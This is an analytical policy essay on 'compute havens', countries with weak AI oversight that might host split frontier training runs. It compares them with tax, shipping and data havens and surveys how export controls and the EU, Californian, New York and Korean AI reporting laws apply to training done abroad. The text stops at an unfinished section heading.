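# Compute havens: countries with weak AI oversight as hosts for split training runs

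## What a compute haven is and what it would have to provide

A compute haven is a country that has usable AI computing capacity and does not require, or does not enforce, reporting of large training runs. The name comes from tax havens, which attract profits that companies earn elsewhere. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) was early to draw the comparison, arguing that once large jurisdictions regulate AI effectively, some firms will look for places that do not, much as shipowners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia. The idea matters more now because developers can spread the training of one model over several distant sites. In principle, a handful of permissive countries could each host part of a training run, and no authority would see all of it.

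Compute havens are so far mostly hypothetical. There is no publicly documented case of a developer moving a training run abroad to avoid AI safety rules. Chinese companies do use third countries to rent American chips they may not import, but that is a separate problem, and much of the confusion about compute havens comes from mixing the two.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for good values for these weights. The software runs a batch of text or images through the network, measures how far off the output was, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this until the developer runs out of data or money, or decides to stop.

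Nearly all of that work is arithmetic, so engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP, the number of operations on real numbers. Compute is the processing power that performs these operations, and the chips that supply it. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical rate, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Developers therefore connect thousands of chips into a cluster that works as one machine. About 29,000 H100s would finish the same run in 100 days.

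Runs of that size are recent. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that training compute for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks these trends, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. The largest run in its public summary trained xAI's Grok 4 and used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

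More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Lawmakers have therefore used compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a legal duty applies, to decide whom to regulate. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". A 2023 United States executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

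Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly as large models multiply and hardware grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and gives a median projection of about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. On the assumptions above, that site would pass 10^26 FLOP in two days if it worked on a single model. A regulator can raise the threshold to keep the caseload manageable, but every increase exempts larger runs from reporting.

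### The case for governing AI through compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that data, algorithms and trained models are hard for regulators to control because they are very easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, and the researchers argue that four properties make them an unusually good point of control.

Large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a building the size of several football fields, a grid connection and permits. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse a user, if necessary by disconnecting it. It is quantifiable too, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Egan and Heim (2023) based a reporting proposal on this property in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Cloud companies already bill customers by the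 chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into total operations. A provider could therefore tell, without looking at a customer's data or code, that the customer has crossed a compute threshold.

The last property is that very few companies make the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short advisory brief, reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues reported that Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data center graphics chips at the time.

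They presented this case as unfinished. A satellite image can show a data center, but not whether its machines are training a model, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, four of the nineteen authors, also warn in their summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that intrusive monitoring could leak private information and entrench authoritarian regimes. They add that several co-authors worked at OpenAI and say it is healthy for readers to be suspicious of that.

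Detectability has since come into the most doubt. According to a footnote in the 2024 paper, training spread over many data centers might undermine it. A year later, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) described that shift as under way. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, as Google had Gemini 1.5, and newer methods reduce the traffic between sites, often by a factor of up to 500. The paper's main concern for regulators is compute structuring, in which a developer divides a run between providers so that no part crosses a reporting threshold. Each provider then sees only a modest-sized customer. A developer might use this to get around the know-your-customer proposal that Egan had co-written, and the paper concludes that work on know-your-customer schemes is moving too slowly to contain the risk. It leaves open how likely developers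 are to try compute structuring.

A second criticism is that compute does not reliably measure capability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some specialised systems also need very little compute. AlphaFold 2, for example, reached superhuman performance at predicting protein structures with fewer than 10^23 operations. Heim and colleagues accept the point about specialised systems, but argue that as long as extra compute keeps improving general ones, the most capable models will come from a few developers with enormous clusters, whatever smaller developers achieve with better algorithms.

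The concentration of supply has held up best. China's Huawei is the obvious candidate to break it, but Epoch AI calculates that even if the company smuggled in ten times China's entire domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% of Nvidia's output. A would-be haven will therefore have trouble getting chips without the knowledge of a very small number of sellers and the governments that regulate them, though it may be able to keep quiet about what the chips are doing.

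### Four conditions that must hold together

A haven needs chips, power, network connections and no enforced duty to report. Many countries lack a reporting duty, but few of them also have the chips, power and network connections.

To host a 10^26 FLOP training run at a single site for 100 days, a country would need about 29,000 H100s, or their equivalent, reserved for one customer throughout. At 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, they would draw about 37 megawatts, plus cooling. That is a large industrial load, but small beside the biggest American sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle campus at about 1,037 megawatts. The chips would also need very fast links to each other inside the building, and the developer would need a dependable connection into the country to send data and fetch results.

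If the run were split equally among four hosts, each would need about 7,200 chips and 9 megawatts, which many more countries could provide. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes how a developer can use compute but does not reduce how much the run needs. Splitting also requires the sites to communicate across borders and makes the developer depend on four governments staying silent instead of one. If one host reports its share, an authority elsewhere has reason to look for the rest.

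The fourth condition covers countries that have little in common. Some have no rules, usually because no large cluster has ever been built there and the legislature has had no reason to consider one. Others have a rule that nobody enforces. A ministry may collect forms from developers but have no engineers to check them, which is why the United Nations brief states that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. A government might also be lenient on purpose, offering freedom from inspection as a reason to build there. Nussbaum's shipping comparison fits this case, since small states that let foreign shipowners use their flags earn a lot by asking little of them.

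These countries can look identical from the outside, because a large training run would go unreported in any of them, but they would respond very differently to pressure. A government that has never considered the matter may pass a law when its trading partners ask for one. A government with a rule only on paper lacks inspectors and technical skill, and other states can help supply both. A government that earns money from leniency would lose that income by complying, so persuasion alone is unlikely to work.

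### What a developer might be trying to escape

People usually assume that a developer would use a compute haven to escape a safety reporting rule at home. A developer in a country with a compute threshold would train abroad to avoid disclosing the run or the results of its safety tests. This classic form of haven remains hypothetical. It requires all four conditions, especially the fourth, because a host that demands the same disclosures offers no advantage.

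United States chip controls are a different target, and Chinese firms are evading, or at least avoiding, them. Washington restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, so Chinese firms rent the chips in other countries and use them remotely, without taking possession. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) distinguishes this from smuggling, which was always illegal, while renting by the hour in Thailand or Malaysia generally was not. Data center staff quoted in Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese article from August 2026 on the growing risks of the practice, said firms commonly compromise by training their models abroad and running them at home. By November, some firms were hurrying to reserve more capacity before the law changed, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report.

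The law changed within days, when BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, announced a rule in mid-November that extends the controls to remote access. The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, computing power above 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the capacity measure in American export rules, and an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The limit is therefore roughly 760 H100s, which would take a little over a year to reach even the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

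A firm in this position needs chips, power and a connection, whether or not the host has an AI safety law. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes reported inquiries by Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, about capacity in Europe, mainly for running models but also for training them. The European Union is not a haven from AI regulation. Offshore rental shows that training abroad is practical and that firms will do it when they have a strong enough reason. It is weak evidence that they will go abroad to avoid safety reporting, which burdens them far less than losing access to the best chips.

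The remaining target is a treaty that does not exist yet, in which a group of states would agree to cap training runs or open them to international inspection. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a country that stayed out could host a forbidden run without breaking any promise. Sastry and colleagues touch on such agreements only briefly, suggesting that satellite imagery of large data centers could help states check on one another. Imagery would help members find a large site in a country outside the treaty, but it would not give them the right to enter it.

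### Who still has authority over a run abroad

A data center in a country without AI rules can still be subject to other states' laws. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) points out that several governments can claim authority over the same data center. The host country has a claim because the chips are on its territory, and the country where the operator is headquartered has one because international law lets states regulate their own nationals abroad. In a sample of 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, American companies operated 18% of the projects by number but 48% by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share of investment value was 56%.

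These figures are rough because they use investment as a proxy for computing capacity, and the researchers stopped collecting data in 2024 and could not identify an operator for 36% of the total value. A legal claim is also weaker than control, which depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the government can compel it. But the figures suggest that a developer looking for a big cluster in a permissive country would often become a customer of an American firm.

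The November rule on remote access reaches further still, because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters. It also adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network as a unified whole, so dividing a job between such sites does not by itself bring it under the limit. But export control officers want to know who is using the chips, while a safety regulator wants to know what the resulting model can do, which an export licence does not show. For any candidate haven, whether moving and splitting a run removes oversight or only changes who exercises it depends on which governments and companies could still see the run and what they would be looking for.

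## How tax, shipping and data havens work, and how they were constrained

Countries were selling relief from other countries' rules long before anyone thought of compute havens. American shipowners began registering vessels in Panama in the 1920s, and tax havens, lightly supervised banks and a short-lived data haven in the North Sea came later. Other governments have had some success against most of them, mainly by pressuring the banks, ports and companies that a haven's customers depend on.

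### Tax havens tend to be well governed

A tax haven offers low tax rates and sometimes secrecy. Multinational companies are the biggest users, at least among those who declare their income. In *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?*, Dharmapala and Hines (2006) report that American companies' subsidiaries in a group of well-known havens reported $57.3 billion of after-tax profit in 2002, while American individuals and trusts reported $7.4 billion of income there.

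Companies can shift profits to a haven without moving much of their business there. A subsidiary in the haven might lend money to the group's factory in a high-tax country. The factory deducts the interest from its taxable profit, and the subsidiary receives it as lightly taxed income. Tax authorities require companies to charge their own subsidiaries what they would charge an unrelated company, but that price is hard to check for assets such as a patent that has never been on the market.

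Countries benefit from being tax havens. Output per person in havens grew by 3.3% a year between 1982 and 1999, compared with a world average of 1.4%. It is therefore surprising that there are only about 40 havens. To explain this, Dharmapala and Hines used a governance index that averages scores for measures such as the rule of law and control of corruption. The world average is about zero, while tax havens averaged 0.73 and other countries −0.13. For a typical country with fewer than a million people, improving governance from Brazil's level to Portugal's raised the estimated chance of being a haven from 24% to 63%.

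The economists think this is because investors must believe the low tax will last. A government that offers a zero rate this year can raise it or seize the assets later, and only some governments can credibly promise not to. American investment in 60 countries in 1999 fits that explanation. In the better-governed half of those countries, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 7% more investment. In the other half, the difference was under 2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

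This is a comparison between countries, so it cannot fully separate cause from effect. In the journal version, *Which countries become tax havens?*, Dharmapala and Hines (2009) call the link an "association", where they had called it an "impact" in the working paper. They also left out Liberia, a haven whose governance score had been sharply lowered by civil war, and the link was weaker in their main models when they put it back. A yes-or-no list of havens also misses large economies that offer some of the same services.

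Still, the finding suggests that AI developers would be unlikely to choose lawless places. The 29,000 H100s needed for a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days would cost close to $900 million at about $30,000 each. Anyone installing them would want working courts and a government that keeps its contracts. A competent state that has chosen light oversight is a more plausible compute haven than a failed state, and it has more to lose if other countries object.

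### What information exchange and the minimum tax achieved

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began its campaign against "harmful tax competition" in 1998 and published a list of uncooperative havens. By 2004, 33 jurisdictions had promised to share information and only five still refused. Most havens had fairly little to lose by promising this, because they attracted business through low tax rates and did not depend on secrecy. Many also agreed to cooperate only if OECD members did the same.

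After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 pushed havens to sign treaties requiring them to hand over bank information on request. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, used bank deposit data to study how savers responded. Savers moved money to havens that had no treaty with their own country, and few seem to have brought it home. As a result, the least cooperative havens gained business.

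Another weakness of on-request exchange was that a tax office had to suspect someone before it could ask. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which began operating in 2017, banks report foreigners' accounts every year and governments pass the data on automatically. *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) found that the standard cut foreigners' deposits in offshore centers by more than a tenth. It also found signs of money moving to the United States, which has not joined. The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* by the EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimates that offshore evasion by individuals fell to about a third of its earlier level in less than ten years.

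That did little about companies, which mostly shift profits openly. The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021, covers groups with annual revenue above €750 million. If a subsidiary pays less than 15% in a haven, the parent company's home country can collect the difference, and if it does not, other countries where the group operates can. The haven can also collect the money first, and several have decided to do so because the companies would otherwise owe it elsewhere. Bermuda, which used to have no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% in 2025.

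*The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit*, by OECD economists Hugger, González Cabral and colleagues (2024), projected that the tax would raise corporate tax revenue worldwide by 6.5% to 8.1%. The projection predates January 2026, when the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from the top-up taxes that home countries and third countries collect. American groups still owe any top-up tax that the haven charges. There is little measured evidence so far on whether profits have moved back.

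This design is useful for compute because it works without the haven's consent. The exemption is a concern, though, because most of the companies able to pay for a very large training run are also American.

### How blacklists work through banks

A country with weak controls on money laundering gains deposits and fees from criminals and corrupt officials because its banks do not ask where money came from. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 created, sets the standards for these controls and checks whether countries meet them. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have committed to fix their deficiencies within an agreed time (FATF, 2026) and a blacklist of countries that are not cooperating.

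Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but banks enforce it. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) explains that banks drop customers in listed countries because checking them costs too much, while investors use the list as a shortcut for judging risk. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) adds that many banks feed the lists into automated compliance systems, so the official announcement itself triggers stricter checks.

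Estimates of how much grey-listing reduces capital inflows vary a lot. Kida and Paetzold studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017 and found an average fall of 7.6% of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui, with data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been grey-listed, found a fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Part of the gap arises because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from the effect of what investors had already worked out during FATF's long evaluation. Some older studies found no clear effect, though they mostly used annual data, which can hide a sudden drop. After a country leaves the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows return, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

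The figures show that a warning with no legal force can be expensive for a country if private companies act on it. As Lagarda and Verastegui note, the figures do not show that listing reduces money laundering. Some of the money may have moved into informal transfers or stablecoins.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 places in June, including Kuwait, Kenya, the British Virgin Islands and Monaco. Monaco had been on the list since June 2024. By mid-October 2026, FATF had found its action plan substantially complete, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). FATF removed Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 30 October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

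A country can satisfy one list's criteria while failing another's. FATF kept Vietnam on its grey list and put it on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, Reuters, 2026). Earlier the same month, the European Union had taken Vietnam off its separate tax blacklist (*Vietnam welcomes EU decision to remove it from tax blacklist*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

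FATF's own blacklist consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Iran and North Korea were already on it in early 2021, and countries that foreign banks mostly avoid anyway have little left to lose by staying on it. Copying these lists for AI would require companies to act on them as banks do, and the obvious candidates are chip suppliers and cloud providers.

### Flags of convenience and port inspections

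On the high seas, a ship is subject mainly to the law of the country whose flag it flies. Shipowners can therefore choose their taxes, labour rules and safety inspections by choosing where to register. A flag of convenience is the flag of a country with which the owner has little other connection. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest registers and earn fees from ships that may never visit. A private company in Virginia runs Liberia's register, which kept operating through the country's civil wars.

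Flag-of-convenience countries score 0.38 on Dharmapala and Hines' governance index, above the world average but well below tax havens. This may be because shipowners leave nothing worth seizing in the host country, so the quality of its government matters less to them.

Direct attempts to restrict flags of convenience failed. A 1986 United Nations convention would have required a stronger link between a ship and the country whose flag it flies, but it never came into force. Inspecting ships in port worked better. In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, European maritime authorities agreed in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding to inspect visiting ships whatever their flag. Inspectors can hold a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. The authorities share their results, check ships more often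 if their flag has a poor inspection record, and can ban repeat offenders from their ports.

*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) analysed Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found 63% fewer defects at a ship's next inspection. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, because inspectors pick out ships that look bad on the day. But delays in port are expensive, and the big registers now have a commercial reason to keep unsafe ships out.

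Port inspection only covers ships that enter the inspecting country's ports. Tankers carrying sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil switch between minor flags, some of them fraudulent, and sail to countries that let them in.

### Why HavenCo failed

HavenCo is the closest precedent for a compute haven. In 2000 its American founders put servers on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied it in the 1960s and declared it a principality. HavenCo sold hosting under Sealand's laws, which prohibited very little. Its founders predicted that annual revenue could reach $65 million by the end of year three, and the Bates family was to receive shares and large cash payments.

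*Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) reports that HavenCo ended up with about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Hosting there cost roughly ten times as much as on land. The dot-com crash did more than any government to cut Sealand off, because HavenCo's fibre-optic provider went bankrupt and HavenCo had to fall back on a satellite link about as fast as a good home connection.

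The bigger problem was that few people needed hosting on Sealand. A company could keep its emails there, but a court in the country where it had its offices and directors could still order it to produce them. Gambling sites had to set up a company in each country where they took payments, and they usually then rented servers there too. Serious criminals could rent an ordinary server with a stolen credit card, so they did not need a friendly jurisdiction.

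HavenCo's business plan had described breach of contract as the only risk from Sealand and called it unlikely. But in 2002 the Bates family refused a film-streaming customer, fearing that the United States would pressure Britain, which would then pressure Sealand. Later that year the family took over the company under an agreement. Co-founder Ryan Lackey says the family broke it within days by keeping the servers and ignoring the debts, but Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this. Consistent with the tax haven research, Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed from too little law, because Sealand had no institutions that could hold its rulers to a promise.

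However, HavenCo sold server hosting, which was cheap and plentiful elsewhere. Large AI clusters are scarce, so a developer who cannot get one at home may accept a worse host abroad.

### How far firms move to escape pollution rules

These cases don't show how strict a rule has to be before a business moves abroad. Economists have studied that question most closely for pollution, where the worry is that factories will move to countries with laxer rules. The effect they find is usually small.

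*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. When an industry's pollution control costs rose by 1%, its net imports from Canada rose by about 0.4% and those from Mexico by about 0.2%. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that the Clean Air Act amendments led regulated American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. These companies did not particularly favour developing countries, where one would expect the weakest rules.

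Pollution control is a small part of most manufacturers' costs, so it seldom outweighs wages, transport or access to customers. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) adds that the industries with the highest pollution control costs tend to be the hardest to move, because they depend on heavy plant or on being close to their markets.

The effect can be much larger when a rule threatens the business itself and an alternative is nearby. In 2008 the United States cut its limit on lead in the air by a factor of ten. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022) that battery recycling then shifted to Mexico, where more babies were born with low birth weight near the recycling plants.

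If AI developers behave like manufacturers, very few will move abroad to avoid reporting a training run, since reporting costs little compared with the cluster. A cap on training runs would be more like the lead limit, and so are the American chip controls that led Chinese firms to rent computing power abroad.

### Where the analogy with AI chips breaks down

A company can move its profits with an accounting entry, and a shipowner can change flags by filing papers. A compute haven needs imported AI chips and power to run them, so it is slower to build and easier to spot than a tax haven. Johannesen and Zucman found that money moved to the next uncooperative country, but this pattern should be weaker for compute because there may be no other country with a spare cluster. Crypto miners have moved between countries quickly, but their machines are far easier to house than AI chips.

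A developer who rents computing power, however, moves only the training job. If several countries already have suitable clusters, the job can move almost as easily as a bank deposit. The physical limits apply to building capacity, so they help regulators less as more large data centers open.

Most tax havens are also small, and so are their electricity grids. Only 8 of the 39 for which Dharmapala and Hines had population figures have more than a million people. Bermuda's electricity demand peaks at about 100 megawatts. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would use more than a third of that, but the island might be able to power a quarter of the run. Splitting a run therefore makes some traditional havens possible hosts.

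Fixed assets also shift bargaining power from the investor to the host country. The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a mining company invests, it can choose between countries, so governments compete for it with tax breaks and promises. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it, and the government can raise taxes, rewrite the contract or seize the site. Many oil-producing states did this in the 1970s, and something similar happened to HavenCo on a smaller scale.

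Vernon's argument only partly fits data centers. The building and its power supply can't be moved, which gives the host government growing leverage over the owner. But the chips are most of the cost and go out of date within a few years, and a government that seized a cluster would have trouble buying the next generation from the same few sellers. In this respect, AI data centers probably resemble factories more than the mines Vernon described. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries*, found that manufacturers, unlike mining companies, did not steadily lose bargaining power, partly because host countries continued to depend on their technology.

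A data center's owner has more reason than a developer who rents it to refuse a job that might anger regulators elsewhere. The developer can finish in 100 days and leave with the weights, but the owner has to deal with its chip suppliers and the host government for years afterwards.

An equivalent of port inspection would work fairly well for developers who want foreign customers. Even if a developer trains a model in a permissive country, governments elsewhere can set conditions for selling it in their markets. This doesn't work if the developer uses the model only in-house or sells it only in countries that set no conditions, much as some tankers avoid ports with strict inspections.

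The slower methods used against tax and shipping havens would work poorly against compute havens. A tax haven has to keep providing its service every year, and a ship keeps returning to port, so pressure that takes years to work can still be effective. A training run happens once, and its product is a file that the developer can copy out of the country. Monaco spent 28 months on the grey list before it satisfied FATF. In that time, a single 29,000-chip cluster could complete eight training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

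## Which AI reporting rules still apply when training moves abroad

Moving a training run abroad does little by itself to free a developer from current AI laws, because most of them apply based on where the developer sells or uses the model. A developer can avoid many of these duties without moving any chips, by staying out of certain markets or keeping the model to itself.

### What brings a developer under a rule

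A state needs some connection to a training run before it can demand a report. It can require reports from companies based there, wherever they train, or from anyone who offers the model to customers there. It can also regulate computing done on its territory, as it does with building permits and grid connections. Only this last kind of rule stops applying just because the chips are in another country.

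| Rule | Models covered | What connects a developer to the rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, for the systemic-risk duties | Placing the model on the EU market | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Training the model; the definition names no location | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Developing, deploying or operating the model in New York | Takes effect in January 2027 |
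| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | Affecting users or markets in Korea | In force since January 2026, with a grace period |
| White House accord | "Frontier models" | The company's signature | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 FLOP | American authority over the company | Revoked in January 2025 |

None of these rules depends only on where the computing happens. New York's comes closest because it covers developers who develop a model in the state, but it also covers those who train a model elsewhere and deploy it in New York.

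Splitting a run doesn't lower its legal compute total either, because the thresholds apply to the whole model. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). The EU also counts the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*. A developer who divides a run among three providers therefore owes the same reports as one who uses a single provider. Splitting the run can only help by making it harder for others to notice that the developer hasn't filed them.

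### The EU AI Act applies to models sold in Europe

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change, shows that this clause stayed the same.

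Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in the same notice that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission learns of an unreported model, it can designate it as a model with systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

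In theory, developers could give notice early, because the Act's preamble points out that they reserve compute in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. But Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page repeats the exemption. A company that has announced a European launch would still find it hard to justify staying silent during training, but one that has not decided where to sell can plausibly claim that the Act does not yet apply. Europe's rule is therefore strong for models on its market but gives it a much weaker claim to early warning of training runs.

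### State laws in the United States

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The definition does not depend on where the developer or the chips are. How far California could enforce the law against a foreign company would depend on the general limits of a state's power over outsiders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so for them the law works as a home-country rule, and training in Asia or the Gulf would not change their duties.

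California's SB 53 does not require developers to announce a training run. They must publish information about a new model when they release it, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The provision that matters most for compute havens concerns models that a company uses only in-house. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), these large developers must tell a state agency about any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers risks from developing and storing a model as well as from using it. The revenue test includes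 companies under common control, so a large developer can't avoid the threshold by training through a small foreign subsidiary.

The agency receives only a summary of the developer's own assessment, so it may learn that a powerful model exists without learning where the developer trained it or how much compute it took.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, quotes the act as covering models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the act now uses revenue instead of compute to define large developers. A small company could rent an enormous cluster and still avoid the heavier duties. Large developers will have to send the state summaries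 of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, as in California. The amended law also lets the state's financial regulator write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That regulator's experience supervising banks with foreign branches may be useful.

Both state laws face opposition from the federal government. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The White House has also proposed federal legislation to override such laws. As of July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed the proposal as not yet enacted. If Congress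 passed it in a form that covered both state laws, their requirements to report on internal use could end, and no other rule in the table would replace them.

### South Korea's threshold and its small penalties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that it applies to foreign systems if they affect users or markets in Korea. If a system's training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP, its operator may have to manage risks over the system's whole life and report the results to the science ministry. The Act applies regardless of where the system was trained, but it places no obligations on a developer with no connection to Korean users or markets.

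A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative only if it meets one of three size tests. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists these as total annual revenue above 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI service revenue above 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in Korea. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the tests too generous and predicts that very few models will ever reach the compute threshold. That prediction looks too low, since Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The penalties are a more serious weakness. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported in September 2025 that the government planned a grace period of at least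 a year.

### The White House accord covers training but reports to company boards

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour both during training and after release. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the results.

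On paper the accord covers more than the EU Act does, since it applies during training, wherever the signatory trains, but no public authority receives a report. The accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors and until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their controls, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

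The administration has prepared a separate framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. In August, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials had finished the framework but would not say whether they would publish it. Washington could learn something about models trained abroad from these reviews, but only if the developers agreed to take part.

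### What happened to the earlier American rules

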